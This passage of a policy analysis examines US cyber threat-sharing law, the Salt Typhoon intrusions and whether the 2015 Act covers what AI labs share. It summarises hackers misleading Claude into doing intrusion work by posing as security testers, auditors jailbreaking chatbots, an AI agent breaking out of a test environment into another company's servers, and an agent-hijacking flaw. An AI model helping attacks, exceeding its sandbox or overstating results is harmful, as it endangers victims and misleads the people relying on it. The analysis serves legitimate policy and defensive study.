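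Lawyers also have their own reason for caution, since they might be blamed for approving a disclosure that ends in a lawsuit but are seldom blamed for blocking a harmless one. At a December 2025 hearing, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2026), the law professor Jamil Jaffer said lawyers tell clients to do "the minimum necessary, at the latest time possible." Jaffer wants Congress to restore the broader liability and regulatory protections in the House's 2011 bill and to let companies report to any agency. That would reduce the handling cost and the loss from exposure, but it wouldn't stop customers from leaving.

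The Energy Department reported "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that receive large numbers of poorly described indicators. Bad data discourages sharing because analysts get less from the system and have less time to write their own reports. The Treasury, in turn, complained that many of its sharing partners sent it inaccurate or vague reports that could overwhelm the people processing them.

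Companies may also get little information back, which gives them less reason to keep reporting. DHS said federal agencies were still reluctant to put information in the part of Automated Indicator Sharing that companies can see, and that some preferred to share only with other agencies. During the 2025 lapse, Health-ISAC's security chief noticed less information arriving from the FBI, DHS and CISA, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), though the government shutdown may explain part of that drop.

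### The duty to tell investors

A company that confirms a serious intrusion may have to announce it. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, but the intruders may still learn from the announcement that the company has found them.

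Telling the FBI about an intrusion creates a record of what the company knew and when. If the company announces the incident two months later, the SEC or a shareholder could use that record to argue that it waited too long. The report to the FBI doesn't start the SEC's four-business-day disclosure deadline, which runs from the company's own decision that the incident is material. The 2015 Act doesn't change the duty to disclose.

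The rule also gives companies one reason to call the FBI early. The attorney general can postpone an announcement that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and companies request the delay through the FBI. In 2024 the Justice Department twice let AT&T delay its announcement that criminals had stolen the call records of nearly all its wireless customers. In the sharing condition, a possible delay adds to the company's own gain from reporting.

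Security chiefs also worry about being sued personally. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security over what they had told investors about the company's defenses, and it quoted employees' internal messages as evidence. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The case probably made some security staff more careful about what they put in writing, even though it wasn't about threat sharing.

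### Salt Typhoon

Telecommunications companies faced all these incentives during Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against them. Debra Jordan, a former Federal Communications Commission (FCC) official, told the Senate hearing that the hackers got into nine of the country's largest communications providers and at least 200 other US organizations. They reached systems that hold law enforcement's wiretap requests, from which China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching.

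Officials began investigating in late spring 2024, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The public learned of the hacks from the press. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) says the press reports appeared in early October and the government confirmed the intrusions afterward.

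On 22 November the chief executives of AT&T and Lumen and the security chief of T-Mobile met White House officials to discuss the intrusions. Later that month T-Mobile's security chief said the company had detected a breach that might be related (Insurance Journal, 2024). By 3 December the FBI and CISA had met scores of companies to help them hunt for the hackers, but officials admitted they had not managed to expel them (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Hundreds of organizations received warnings in December that the hackers might have compromised them.

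These dates show when companies spoke publicly or met officials, but not when each company first told the government what it had found. The companies and agencies don't appear to have published that.

Some companies may have avoided finding out whether they had been hacked. Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025) reports that outside lawyers told incident response staff at two major telecommunications providers not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. This claim comes from one anonymous person, who didn't name the companies, so it doesn't show how common such advice was.

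The advice would make sense for a company that cared only about its legal exposure. Once it confirms an intrusion, it may have to tell investors, customers and regulators, and the 2015 Act doesn't shield it from those consequences. If it never searches, it has nothing to share. Its customers suffer most of the harm, because the hackers can keep reading their messages.

The government also made cooperation less rewarding. In June 2025 CISA and the FBI still had different lists of victims, so a company could have got different answers from each. Jaffer told the Senate that the government had earlier seen the hackers in other systems without realizing who they were. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband providers, testified that companies sometimes had to help agencies coordinate with each other.

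Some things did improve. By May 2025 CISA and the FBI had a joint campaign to notify affected companies, sometimes giving them new data every hour, according to Defense One. Mayer said communications providers now attend classified briefings every two weeks. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said partnerships between industry and government had improved since the campaign. He also said companies that contacted the FBI and CISA early had been "without a doubt the most successful" at limiting the damage, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

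That may be true even if the FBI didn't cause it. A company with a strong security team is more likely to find the hackers early, more confident about calling the FBI, and better at removing the hackers with or without help. The FBI also has a reason to make this claim, since it wants companies to call. The claim would be more convincing if the FBI compared companies whose defenses were similar before the attack. Machtinger added that the threat from Salt Typhoon was still ongoing.

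### Regulation after the attack

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that an existing wiretap law required phone companies to secure their networks. It also proposed making communications providers certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk. On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, it reversed the ruling and withdrew the proposal, citing the providers' agreement to take extensive steps voluntarily.

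Mayer argued at the hearing that detailed mandates discourage sharing. If every departure from a required standard can bring a penalty, a company will be careful about whom it tells. Jordan, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for network security at the time of the ruling, doubted that providers would do enough unless somebody checked.

Both had an interest in the outcome, and both could be right, because a security rule may force a company to fix weaknesses and also make it less open about those that remain. If Mayer's argument is correct, the FCC's reversal should have increased sharing, but there is no public measure of how much phone companies share. The improvement Machtinger described seems to have begun before the reversal, when the companies still faced the prospect of new rules.

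A government can reduce this conflict by separating the people who investigate what went wrong from those who punish companies for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and industry experts, worked this way. It could not fine companies or compel testimony. Its reports gave all companies lessons that an individual company had little reason to publish.

Cooperating could still damage a company's reputation. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email, although Microsoft had cooperated with the review. Companies that saw this might share less in future reviews. But the board was also the body most likely to establish what phone companies and agencies knew about Salt Typhoon and when they told each other. The administration disbanded it in 2025 before it could finish that investigation,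 and no one has since published a full account.

### Making exposure less likely

A sharing group can make exposure less likely by staying small. If each recipient of a report had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with 20 recipients and about 27% with 321, the number of organizations in JCDC in 2024. A company might therefore tell a small working group something that it wouldn't post to the full membership.

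When companies withhold information, fewer defenders learn about the threat. An information-sharing group can reach more of them by first sharing the details among a few analysts, then sending everyone a version that doesn't identify the victim.

It also helps if a company knows the analyst who will receive its report. The company can ask who else will see the report and has someone to complain to if it spreads further. The analyst learns what the company finds useful and can send back better answers. Gordon and colleagues called informal sharing between individuals useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral," and CISA's staff cuts have ended many of these relationships.

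Senders use Traffic Light Protocol labels to limit how widely recipients may share a report. Recipients can still forward the report, so labels work best when the sender can find out who ignored them, which is much easier in a group of 20 than in a group of 300. The 2015 Act also gives labels some legal force.

### Requiring members to contribute

Small groups and labels reduce the risk of sharing but don't stop members from free-riding. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit whose members are mostly security vendors, therefore requires every member to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence. It tells members which company supplied each contribution but removes information that identifies victims. It also asks members to add context, such as how an indicator fits into an attack.

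This makes access to everyone else's intelligence part of what a company gains by sharing. If that access is worth $50,000 a year to the bank in the earlier example and the minimum is ten reports a year, each required report brings the bank another $5,000, which raises its gain to $10,000. That is more than the expected cost of $8,000, so the bank shares.

The incentive to share ends once a member meets the minimum. The bank's eleventh report of the year wouldn't earn it any more access, so it would go back to withholding. Members could also meet the minimum by submitting many indicators that take little effort to collect, though asking for context discourages this.

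The rule suits security vendors, which collect threat data as part of their business, but it would work badly for a national warning system. A small hospital with no analysts has little to contribute and is among the organizations that most need warnings, so CISA can't reasonably withhold them.

Phone companies are trying something closer to an ordinary ISAC. Mayer told the Senate in December 2025 that the security chiefs of major North American carriers were setting up a new ISAC to share threat data in real time and analyze it together. Many of its members compete with each other for customers, even though they face the same attackers.

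### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of companies from different industries, launched in February 2026. Its members include JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. Geller reported in May that the group was emerging as some operators of essential services lost faith in the federal government's "willingness and ability to help them."

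That is a reporter's description of some operators, not a survey, and the alliance's existence is only modest evidence for it. Companies that are satisfied with the government also form such groups, because a bank and a power company need a joint crisis plan whoever runs CISA. But the launch followed CISA's staff cuts and the closure of the advisory council, which fits a loss of confidence. AT&T had also just been through the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

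The alliance's mix of industries gives it an advantage over a group of competitors. JPMorgan Chase can't operate for long without electricity and phone lines, so it loses money if attackers disable AT&T or a power company. Warning them helps protect services the bank depends on, so it may be worthwhile even if nobody sends a warning in return. Members also have less to fear from a leak within the group, because a power company has little to gain from a bank losing customers.

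This advantage applies only to the companies that members depend on. JPMorgan Chase has a strong commercial reason to warn AT&T, but much less reason to warn a rural hospital.

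## What AI labs could share and whether the 2015 Act covers it

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can see attacks that banks and phone companies can't. Hackers who use a lab's model to break into a network leave a record of their requests with the lab, sometimes before the victim notices the attack. Labs also use their models to find flaws in other people's software, and rivals try to copy the models. Axios reported that Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, told lawmakers that companies would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for reporting new AI threats.

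The 2015 Act protects the information a lab shares only if it is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Both terms concern harm to computer systems and the information on them. The Act can therefore protect a lab that reports a hacker, but not one that warns that its model can help someone plan a bombing.

The table applies the U.S. Code's definitions to what labs might share. Courts don't appear to have ruled on any of these cases. "Outside" means only that the Act doesn't protect the sharing, which may still be lawful, as sharing simple indicators was before 2015.

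| What a lab might share | Status under the Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and servers of hackers who use its model | Covered | They describe an attack on someone's computers |
| Signs of an attempt to steal a model's weights | Covered | The weights are information on a computer system |
| A flaw that its model finds in software or cryptography | Covered | A vulnerability counts even if nobody has used it |
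| How its own agent broke into another company's systems | Covered | The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker |
| How its agent got from a test environment into the lab's own network | Arguable | The lab ran the agent and owns the network |
| Accounts and query patterns used for distillation | Arguable | The copier may not have harmed a system or exposed secret information |
| A trick for getting past a model's safeguards | Arguable | It depends on what the safeguards protect |
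| A user's name and prompts | Arguable | Only what is needed to describe a threat qualifies |
| A model's ability to help with a physical attack | Outside | The attack isn't on or through a computer system |
| Use of a model to write propaganda | Outside | It harms no computer system, and the First Amendment may protect it |

### Hackers who use a lab's model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to break into organizations' networks. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each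 looked harmless. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords to move further into a network.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Much of this therefore probably happened just before the Act first lapsed on 30 September.

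The Act clearly covers this kind of information. The flaws the hackers used, the servers they worked from and a description of what they stole are all on its list of indicators. A company may share indicators to protect anyone's systems, so the Act applies even though the hackers were attacking other organizations and not Anthropic.

A lab's logs need more checking than a firewall's. Claude often overstated its success to the hackers, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. If a lab passed on such claims unchecked, it could tell a company about a breach that never happened.

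Anthropic's public report explains the hackers' methods at length but contains no addresses or file hashes that a firewall could use. Hashes would have added little, because the hackers relied mostly on widely available security testing tools. Anthropic doesn't say what it gave the authorities privately.

Each lab also sees only the use of its own models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several companies' AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. Each company could have seen only part of that attack. The Act's antitrust exemption would let these competitors combine what they saw.

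Labs can also share defensive measures with each other, such as a rule that detects hackers' requests. The Act is less helpful when a lab bans an account. It permits a company to run defensive measures on its own systems to protect its own rights or property, but a ban may mainly protect someone else, such as a hospital the user was attacking. The Act's liability protection also doesn't cover running defensive measures, so a lab would do better to rely on its terms of service.

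### Stolen weights and newly found flaws

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission or monitoring. Public accounts of attempts to steal weights are scarce. The closest well-known case is Operation Aurora in 2009. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) recounts how Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole intellectual property from Google and dozens of other technology companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a House AI bill that would have GAO audit the security of model weights. If Congress passes it, more about such attempts may become public.

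The law treats the theft of model weights like the theft of any other valuable file. A lab can share the thieves' malware and network addresses, and it can name the model they took, because the Act's list of what can be shared includes a description of stolen information. If the thief is an employee, the lab can describe the method, but the employee's name may fit only the list's catch-all item, which doesn't override other laws.

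Flaws that AI models find are a newer kind of information. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. Both companies are withholding their methods and intend to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

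The 2015 Act defines a security vulnerability to include any attribute of software or of a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Encryption is a security control, and a cryptographic algorithm is a procedure that software carries out, so a mathematical weakness in the algorithm should qualify, and a lab can share it before any attack occurs.

The Act protects less of the information surrounding a vulnerability, because an indicator must be "necessary to describe or identify" the vulnerability itself. Officials may need the mathematics to confirm the weakness, but not the details of how the lab trained the model that found it. Those details would help officials judge how soon another country's model might make the same discovery, but they are probably outside the Act. The Act also doesn't authorize labs to tell foreign governments, even if their citizens use the same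 cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which agency they told first. If it wasn't CISA, the 2015 Act's bar on lawsuits may not apply, but it is hard to see who would sue. The Act's exemption from public records laws probably matters more to them, and it applies whichever federal agency receives the information.

### Agents that get out of test environments

Labs test AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, in environments meant to contain them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) mentions that during an evaluation, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

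The Act defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its information. This probably covers an AI agent's actions, though a lawyer might argue that only a person can make an effort. That reading would also exclude a computer worm that spreads without human direction, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. The lab can therefore tell the victim and CISA which flaw its agent used and what the agent reached.

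An agent that reaches only the lab's own network is less clearly a threat, because the lab started the agent and owns everything it touched. But the flaw in the test environment is still a security vulnerability, so the lab can warn others who use the same software.

The Act is less reassuring to a lab in this position than to an ordinary victim, because the lab's own software broke into another company's server. That company can still sue, prosecutors may use the lab's report in a computer fraud case, and the Act's limit on regulators may not protect the lab, since the break-in may not count as a "lawful" activity. The lab's lawyers could therefore advise it to say as little as possible, even though the Act clearly lets it share the technical details.

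### Distillation

In a distillation attack, a company queries a rival's model at scale, against the rival's terms, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like normal use by a busy programmer. The pattern is easier to see across many accounts, and if a company queries several labs' models, the labs may be able to detect it only by sharing information.

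Distillation is hard to fit under the 2015 Act because it uses the service much as a customer would. The lab would have sold most of these answers to any eligible customer. The system keeps working, nobody alters its data, and nobody takes the weights. The lab loses its lead over a competitor, but that harm isn't listed in the Act's definition of a threat.

The lab can still make a respectable argument that the Act covers distillation campaigns. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that these campaigns use false identities and resold accounts to get around restrictions on where people can use the models. The Act's list of indicators includes methods of unauthorized remote use of a computer system, which describes these campaigns fairly well. If the lab hides its model's step-by-step reasoning and the copier tricks the model into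 revealing it, the lab can also claim a loss of confidentiality.

The Act's exclusion for conduct that "solely involves" a violation of consumer terms of service is narrow. A developer who connects a program to a model may have agreed to business terms instead of consumer terms, and using a false identity may be fraud as well as a violation. Even when the exclusion doesn't apply, the lab has to show an effort to harm a system or the information on it.

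A more ambitious argument is that distillation is a cybersecurity threat because it "may result in" a later attack. Just Security points out that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and that anyone can download and alter it if its maker publishes the weights. Someone could then use it for hacking. This argument stretches the definition too far, since the same reasoning would also cover a hacking textbook.

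Whether the 2015 Act covers a lab's warning that someone is copying its model probably depends most on how the copier got access. If the copier hijacked real customers' accounts, the Act covers the warning. If it opened accounts under false names, coverage is uncertain. If it paid for access under its own name and broke a promise not to train a rival model, the Act probably doesn't apply.

This uncertainty seems to limit what labs discuss with each other. Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." He also said that distillation had helped cut the US lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

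Besides antitrust law, competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation between labs, as Just Security acknowledges. A lab that describes how it detects attempts to copy its models gives its competitors a useful tool and reveals something about its customers, so it could withhold this information even if its lawyers had no objection.

### Dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards

In spring 2026, government auditors got four popular AI services to produce usable plans for physical attacks, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The requests triggered the services' safeguards each time, but the auditors bypassed them using common techniques.

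The Act doesn't protect a lab that warns a rival about such an ability. Congress wrote the Act to protect computers, so a threat has to be an action on or through a computer system. Even a plan to attack the power grid falls outside the definition if the attacker would damage equipment by physical means. The definition also excludes a model's knowledge of biological weapons and a model that deceives its testers without interfering with any system, though warnings about such dangers may be the most serious a lab ever gives.

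Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, are harder to classify. The Act covers methods of defeating a "security control," meaning a control that protects computer systems and their information. A model's refusal to help with hacking arguably fits that definition because it protects the systems the user wants to attack, but a refusal to help with explosives doesn't, because it protects people.

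Many jailbreaks work on both kinds of refusal. The lab could share such a jailbreak as a way of getting hacking help, and its rivals could then fix their safeguards against every use of it. The lab would have to leave out examples involving explosives, or share them without the Act's protection.

### What users tell a chatbot

Most of the evidence about misuse is in users' conversations. The Act lets a lab scan them for signs of hacking, even where wiretap law might otherwise be an obstacle, because the lab is monitoring its own system for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act does not authorize scanning for bomb plots, so a lab that does this has to rely on its users' consent or other law. The same software may therefore scan for both under different legal rules.

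Suppose someone hijacks a nurse's AI account and uses it to attack a hospital. The hijacker's instructions to the model describe the attack, so the lab can share them. The same account contains the nurse's questions about her divorce and a patient's symptoms. The lab must remove anything it knows to be personal information unrelated to the attack. The nurse's account name might be directly related, like the hijacked email address in the government's guidance, but only if recipients need it to recognize the attack.

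The Act's privacy safeguards are weaker for conversations than for the standardized fields of Automated Indicator Sharing, because prompts are free text that can contain almost anything. A lab could miss much of the personal information in them without breaking the rule, though it can't send whole conversations in bulk.

A suspicious prompt may also be innocent, such as a novelist's question about how a character might break into a bank's network. The lab therefore needs some evidence of an actual or likely attack before it reports the user under the Act.

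Labs could reduce the privacy risk by sharing hashes of prompts instead of their text. Just Security lists these hashes among the information that could help against distillation, along with account details, network origins and patterns of behavior. By comparing hashes, two labs could check whether they had received the same prompt. But changing one word produces a different hash, so this would catch only copiers who reuse their prompts exactly.

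### Whether to renew the Act first or amend it

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. That omission doesn't by itself exclude AI, since an AI lab's servers are computer systems. The Service suggests that Congress could add new kinds of attack to the definitions or make the language general enough to cover later technology. The same note wrongly lists industrial control systems among the technologies that the definitions don't explicitly cover, when the definition of an information system names them.

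Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the 2015 Act's definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should update them for things like distillation attacks. That seems right, since hacking with a lab's model, theft of weights and newly found flaws are all AI risks that the Act covers. Schiff's office therefore goes too far in claiming that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection, as does Just Security in writing that the Act "does not cover the current set of risks." Both claims are more accurate for dangerous abilities and, to a lesser extent, distillation.

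Uncertainty about the law can discourage companies from sharing information even when the law protects them. CNAS argued in an article co-written by Daniel that companies don't know which AI issues the Act covers. It found that the DHS guidance, last updated in November 2025, didn't mention AI. DHS and the Justice Department could reduce this uncertainty without Congress by adding AI examples to the guidance, as they did in 2024 for victims' names. An example of a lab reporting hackers would take them little work. But the guidance isn't binding, so it would help less with distillation, where a court might disagree with the agencies.

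CNAS wants Congress to expressly protect the sharing of distillation indicators, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also suggests adding defensive techniques and procedures, although the 2015 Act's definition of a defensive measure already includes both if a company applies them to a computer system.

The distillation proposal would settle the main doubt, but it could also affect innocent customers. A startup that sends thousands of similar questions to test its own product might appear to be copying the model. Under an amended Act, a lab could send that customer's query patterns to its rivals and to CISA despite privacy laws, and the customer might be unable to sue. Congress could limit this by covering only access obtained by deception, which would exclude ordinary customers who use a model heavily.

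Starks reports that business groups want a ten-year renewal this year. Securing that before adding new definitions makes sense, because the definitions would be little use if the Act had expired. But a clean ten-year extension would remove the deadline that forces Congress to revisit it. Daniel's medium-term renewal would keep some of that pressure.

GAO's November report supports better sharing in general terms. Several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in using AI for cyber defense, and GAO lists improved threat sharing among 16 policy options. It presents these as choices for policymakers, which is weaker support than a recommendation.

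### Bills with AI terms

The most developed proposal leaves the 2015 Act alone and creates a separate antitrust exemption. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help each other with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk." The term covers six kinds of risk:

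- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
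- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

The bill defines unauthorized access to include copying a model's weights and systematically querying a model to reproduce its abilities. That definition would remove much of the doubt about distillation in antitrust cases. The bill would also cover most of the dangerous abilities that the 2015 Act leaves out, though it doesn't mention propaganda.

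The exemption would be harder to use than the one in the 2015 Act. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. This could be hard to prove in distillation cases, because a lab that stops a Chinese competitor from copying its model protects its own sales as well as national security. A plaintiff would argue that protecting sales was a substantial part of the lab's purpose.

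Labs also may not know at first whether a group of false accounts belongs to a Chinese or an American company. The bill defines a risk as the "potential" for such copying, so a lab could probably share information before it had identified the copier. If the copier turned out to be American, later exchanges about it might lose the exemption.

The bill would extend only the existing antitrust protection to AI threats, although a statement of support published by Rep. George Whitesides's office describes it more broadly as extending existing protections. If a lab told a rival that a customer was a suspected copier and the customer sued for breach of privacy, the bill would give the lab no defense. It also wouldn't protect reports to CISA, preserve legal privilege or override the Stored Communications Act.

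The bill goes further than the 2015 Act in that it would let labs agree to delay or limit the release of a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, referred to exchanging information to coordinate such delays or limits. The July text expressly allows the agreements themselves. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase AI risks overall.

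Johnson reports that a third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would first require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing among developers of open models. The institute would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from the same four countries. A good definition would help labs identify and describe these attacks consistently, but voluntary standards can't give labs immunity from lawsuits.

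## How AI labs share security information with governments now

AI labs have no single agreed place to report what they find, and instead use, or have signed up to, about a dozen arrangements. Some extend the work that CISA and the NSA already do with other companies, and others let government testers examine the models. Several are little more than announcements. The table shows where each stood on 6 December 2026. "Operating" means only that people have used the arrangement.

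| Channel | Status | What labs provide | What they get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | Operating, with a playbook for AI incidents since January 2025 | Reports of attacks on AI systems | Warnings and contact with other companies |
| NSA AI Security Center | Operating | Information about threats to AI | Published guidance |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Operating | Access to models | Test results |
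| Early-access framework | Finished in August 2026, unpublished, no known use | Models, before other outside partners get them | Possibly results of classified tests |
| Project Glasswing | Launched in April 2026 | A restricted model, for selected organizations | Partners' findings |
| Gold Eagle | Taking in reports since July 2026, but not open to the public | Flaws in software | Help with ranking and fixing them |
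| Frontier Model Forum | Operating, among companies only | Flaws, threats and worrying abilities | The same from other members |
| AI information sharing center | Proposed in July 2025, no sign of an opening | | |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, first deadline 31 December | No threat reports among its known terms | |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October 2026 | Not public | Not public |
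| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Access to models | Test results |
| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents | Alerts from other signers |

### Reporting attacks to CISA

JCDC held its first AI exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where officials and companies, including OpenAI, talked through a simulated attack on an AI system. It held a second that September at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs. CISA published the resulting *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad.

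The playbook is for companies that develop, supply or use AI, and everything in it is voluntary. It has checklists of what to report, such as how the company noticed a problem, which model and systems it affected, and what the company has done about it. It also describes what CISA may do next, including comparing the report with others, telling affected suppliers and publishing a warning.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as one that endangers an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or creates, or the information on either. Theft of a model's weights fits that definition, but a hacker's use of a lab's model to attack a hospital fits it poorly, because the model is working normally and the hospital may not use AI at all. A lab can report that hacker to CISA as any company would, but the playbook gives less guidance on what to send.

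The playbook refers companies to the 2015 Act for legal protection. That protection is uncertain for information that labs, like other participants, share in JCDC's chat channels. If the Act lapses, labs would have to rely on weaker assurances, such as CISA's promise not to release anything exempt under FOIA. One exemption CISA lists, for trade secrets and confidential business information, doesn't depend on the 2015 Act.

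CISA doesn't appear to have published how many AI incident reports it has received through the playbook. In its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, the best-known case, Anthropic says only that it worked with the authorities, not whether it used the playbook. JCDC lost most of its contractors six months after CISA published the playbook.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It works with companies, universities and foreign partners to protect AI systems, particularly those the military and intelligence agencies use. Its most visible product is advice, such as the guide to deploying AI systems securely that it published with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies in April 2024.

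In June 2026 a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, broadened the center's task. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum directs the NSA, through the center, and several other agencies to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, testing systems together and giving technical support. The memorandum gives the center a reason to tell a lab which foreign hackers are trying to steal its model weights, but nobody has published an example of it doing so.

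AI labs may be easier to brief than most companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks. This work normally requires some staff with security clearances, who could also attend classified briefings about threats to their own company, within the usual limits on using what they hear.

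A lab that reports an attack to the center faces the same legal risk as a defense contractor.

### Letting government testers use the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST writes technical standards and cannot fine companies or prosecute anyone.

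Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. The agreements would give the institute access to both companies' major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Around May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

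The testers learn what a model can do by using it rather than relying on the lab's description. Testing can therefore cover the dangerous abilities that the 2015 Act leaves out. A lab that thinks its model might help someone make a biological weapon can ask CAISI to check, and it needs no liability shield if it owns the model and has agreed to the test. The lab is protected by ordinary trade secret law and by the agreement, most of whose terms aren't public.

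The best evidence that labs get something useful back comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 it reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could have controlled that computer remotely during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

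This is a better record than Automated Indicator Sharing has, since CISA can't tell which of that system's indicators anyone used. But it is a favorable example that the company chose to publish. The agreements didn't require CAISI to publish its tests, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they didn't cover every leading AI company. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often testers find nothing, or find something that a lab declines to fix.

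### The early-access framework

A June 2026 executive order gives the NSA, CISA and the Treasury a larger part in this kind of testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed them to write classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."

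The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a lab could ask whether its new model qualifies. If it does, the lab could let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as a bank or a power company. The lab and the government would choose those partners together. The partners could then look for flaws in their own systems before hackers had the model.

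Officials met the order's deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) found that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. There is less reason to hide the rules on what officials may do with a model once they have it.

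Those rules matter because the NSA also hacks foreign networks. If a lab's model found a serious flaw in a widely used email program during the 30 days, the agency might want to keep the flaw secret so it could exploit it. The government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws should apply, but it also allows secrecy. The order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure of the models but doesn't specify them. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab that wants a firm promise needs a contract.

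Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on these models authorizes a licensing requirement. But labs know that the government can act against them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A lab might conclude that letting officials test a powerful model early would avoid a surprise later, or that it would give them a reason to stop the release.

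The same report describes two further drawbacks for labs. Officials may ask more probing questions about how a lab built and tested its model, and a government store of sensitive details about several labs' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

### Project Glasswing

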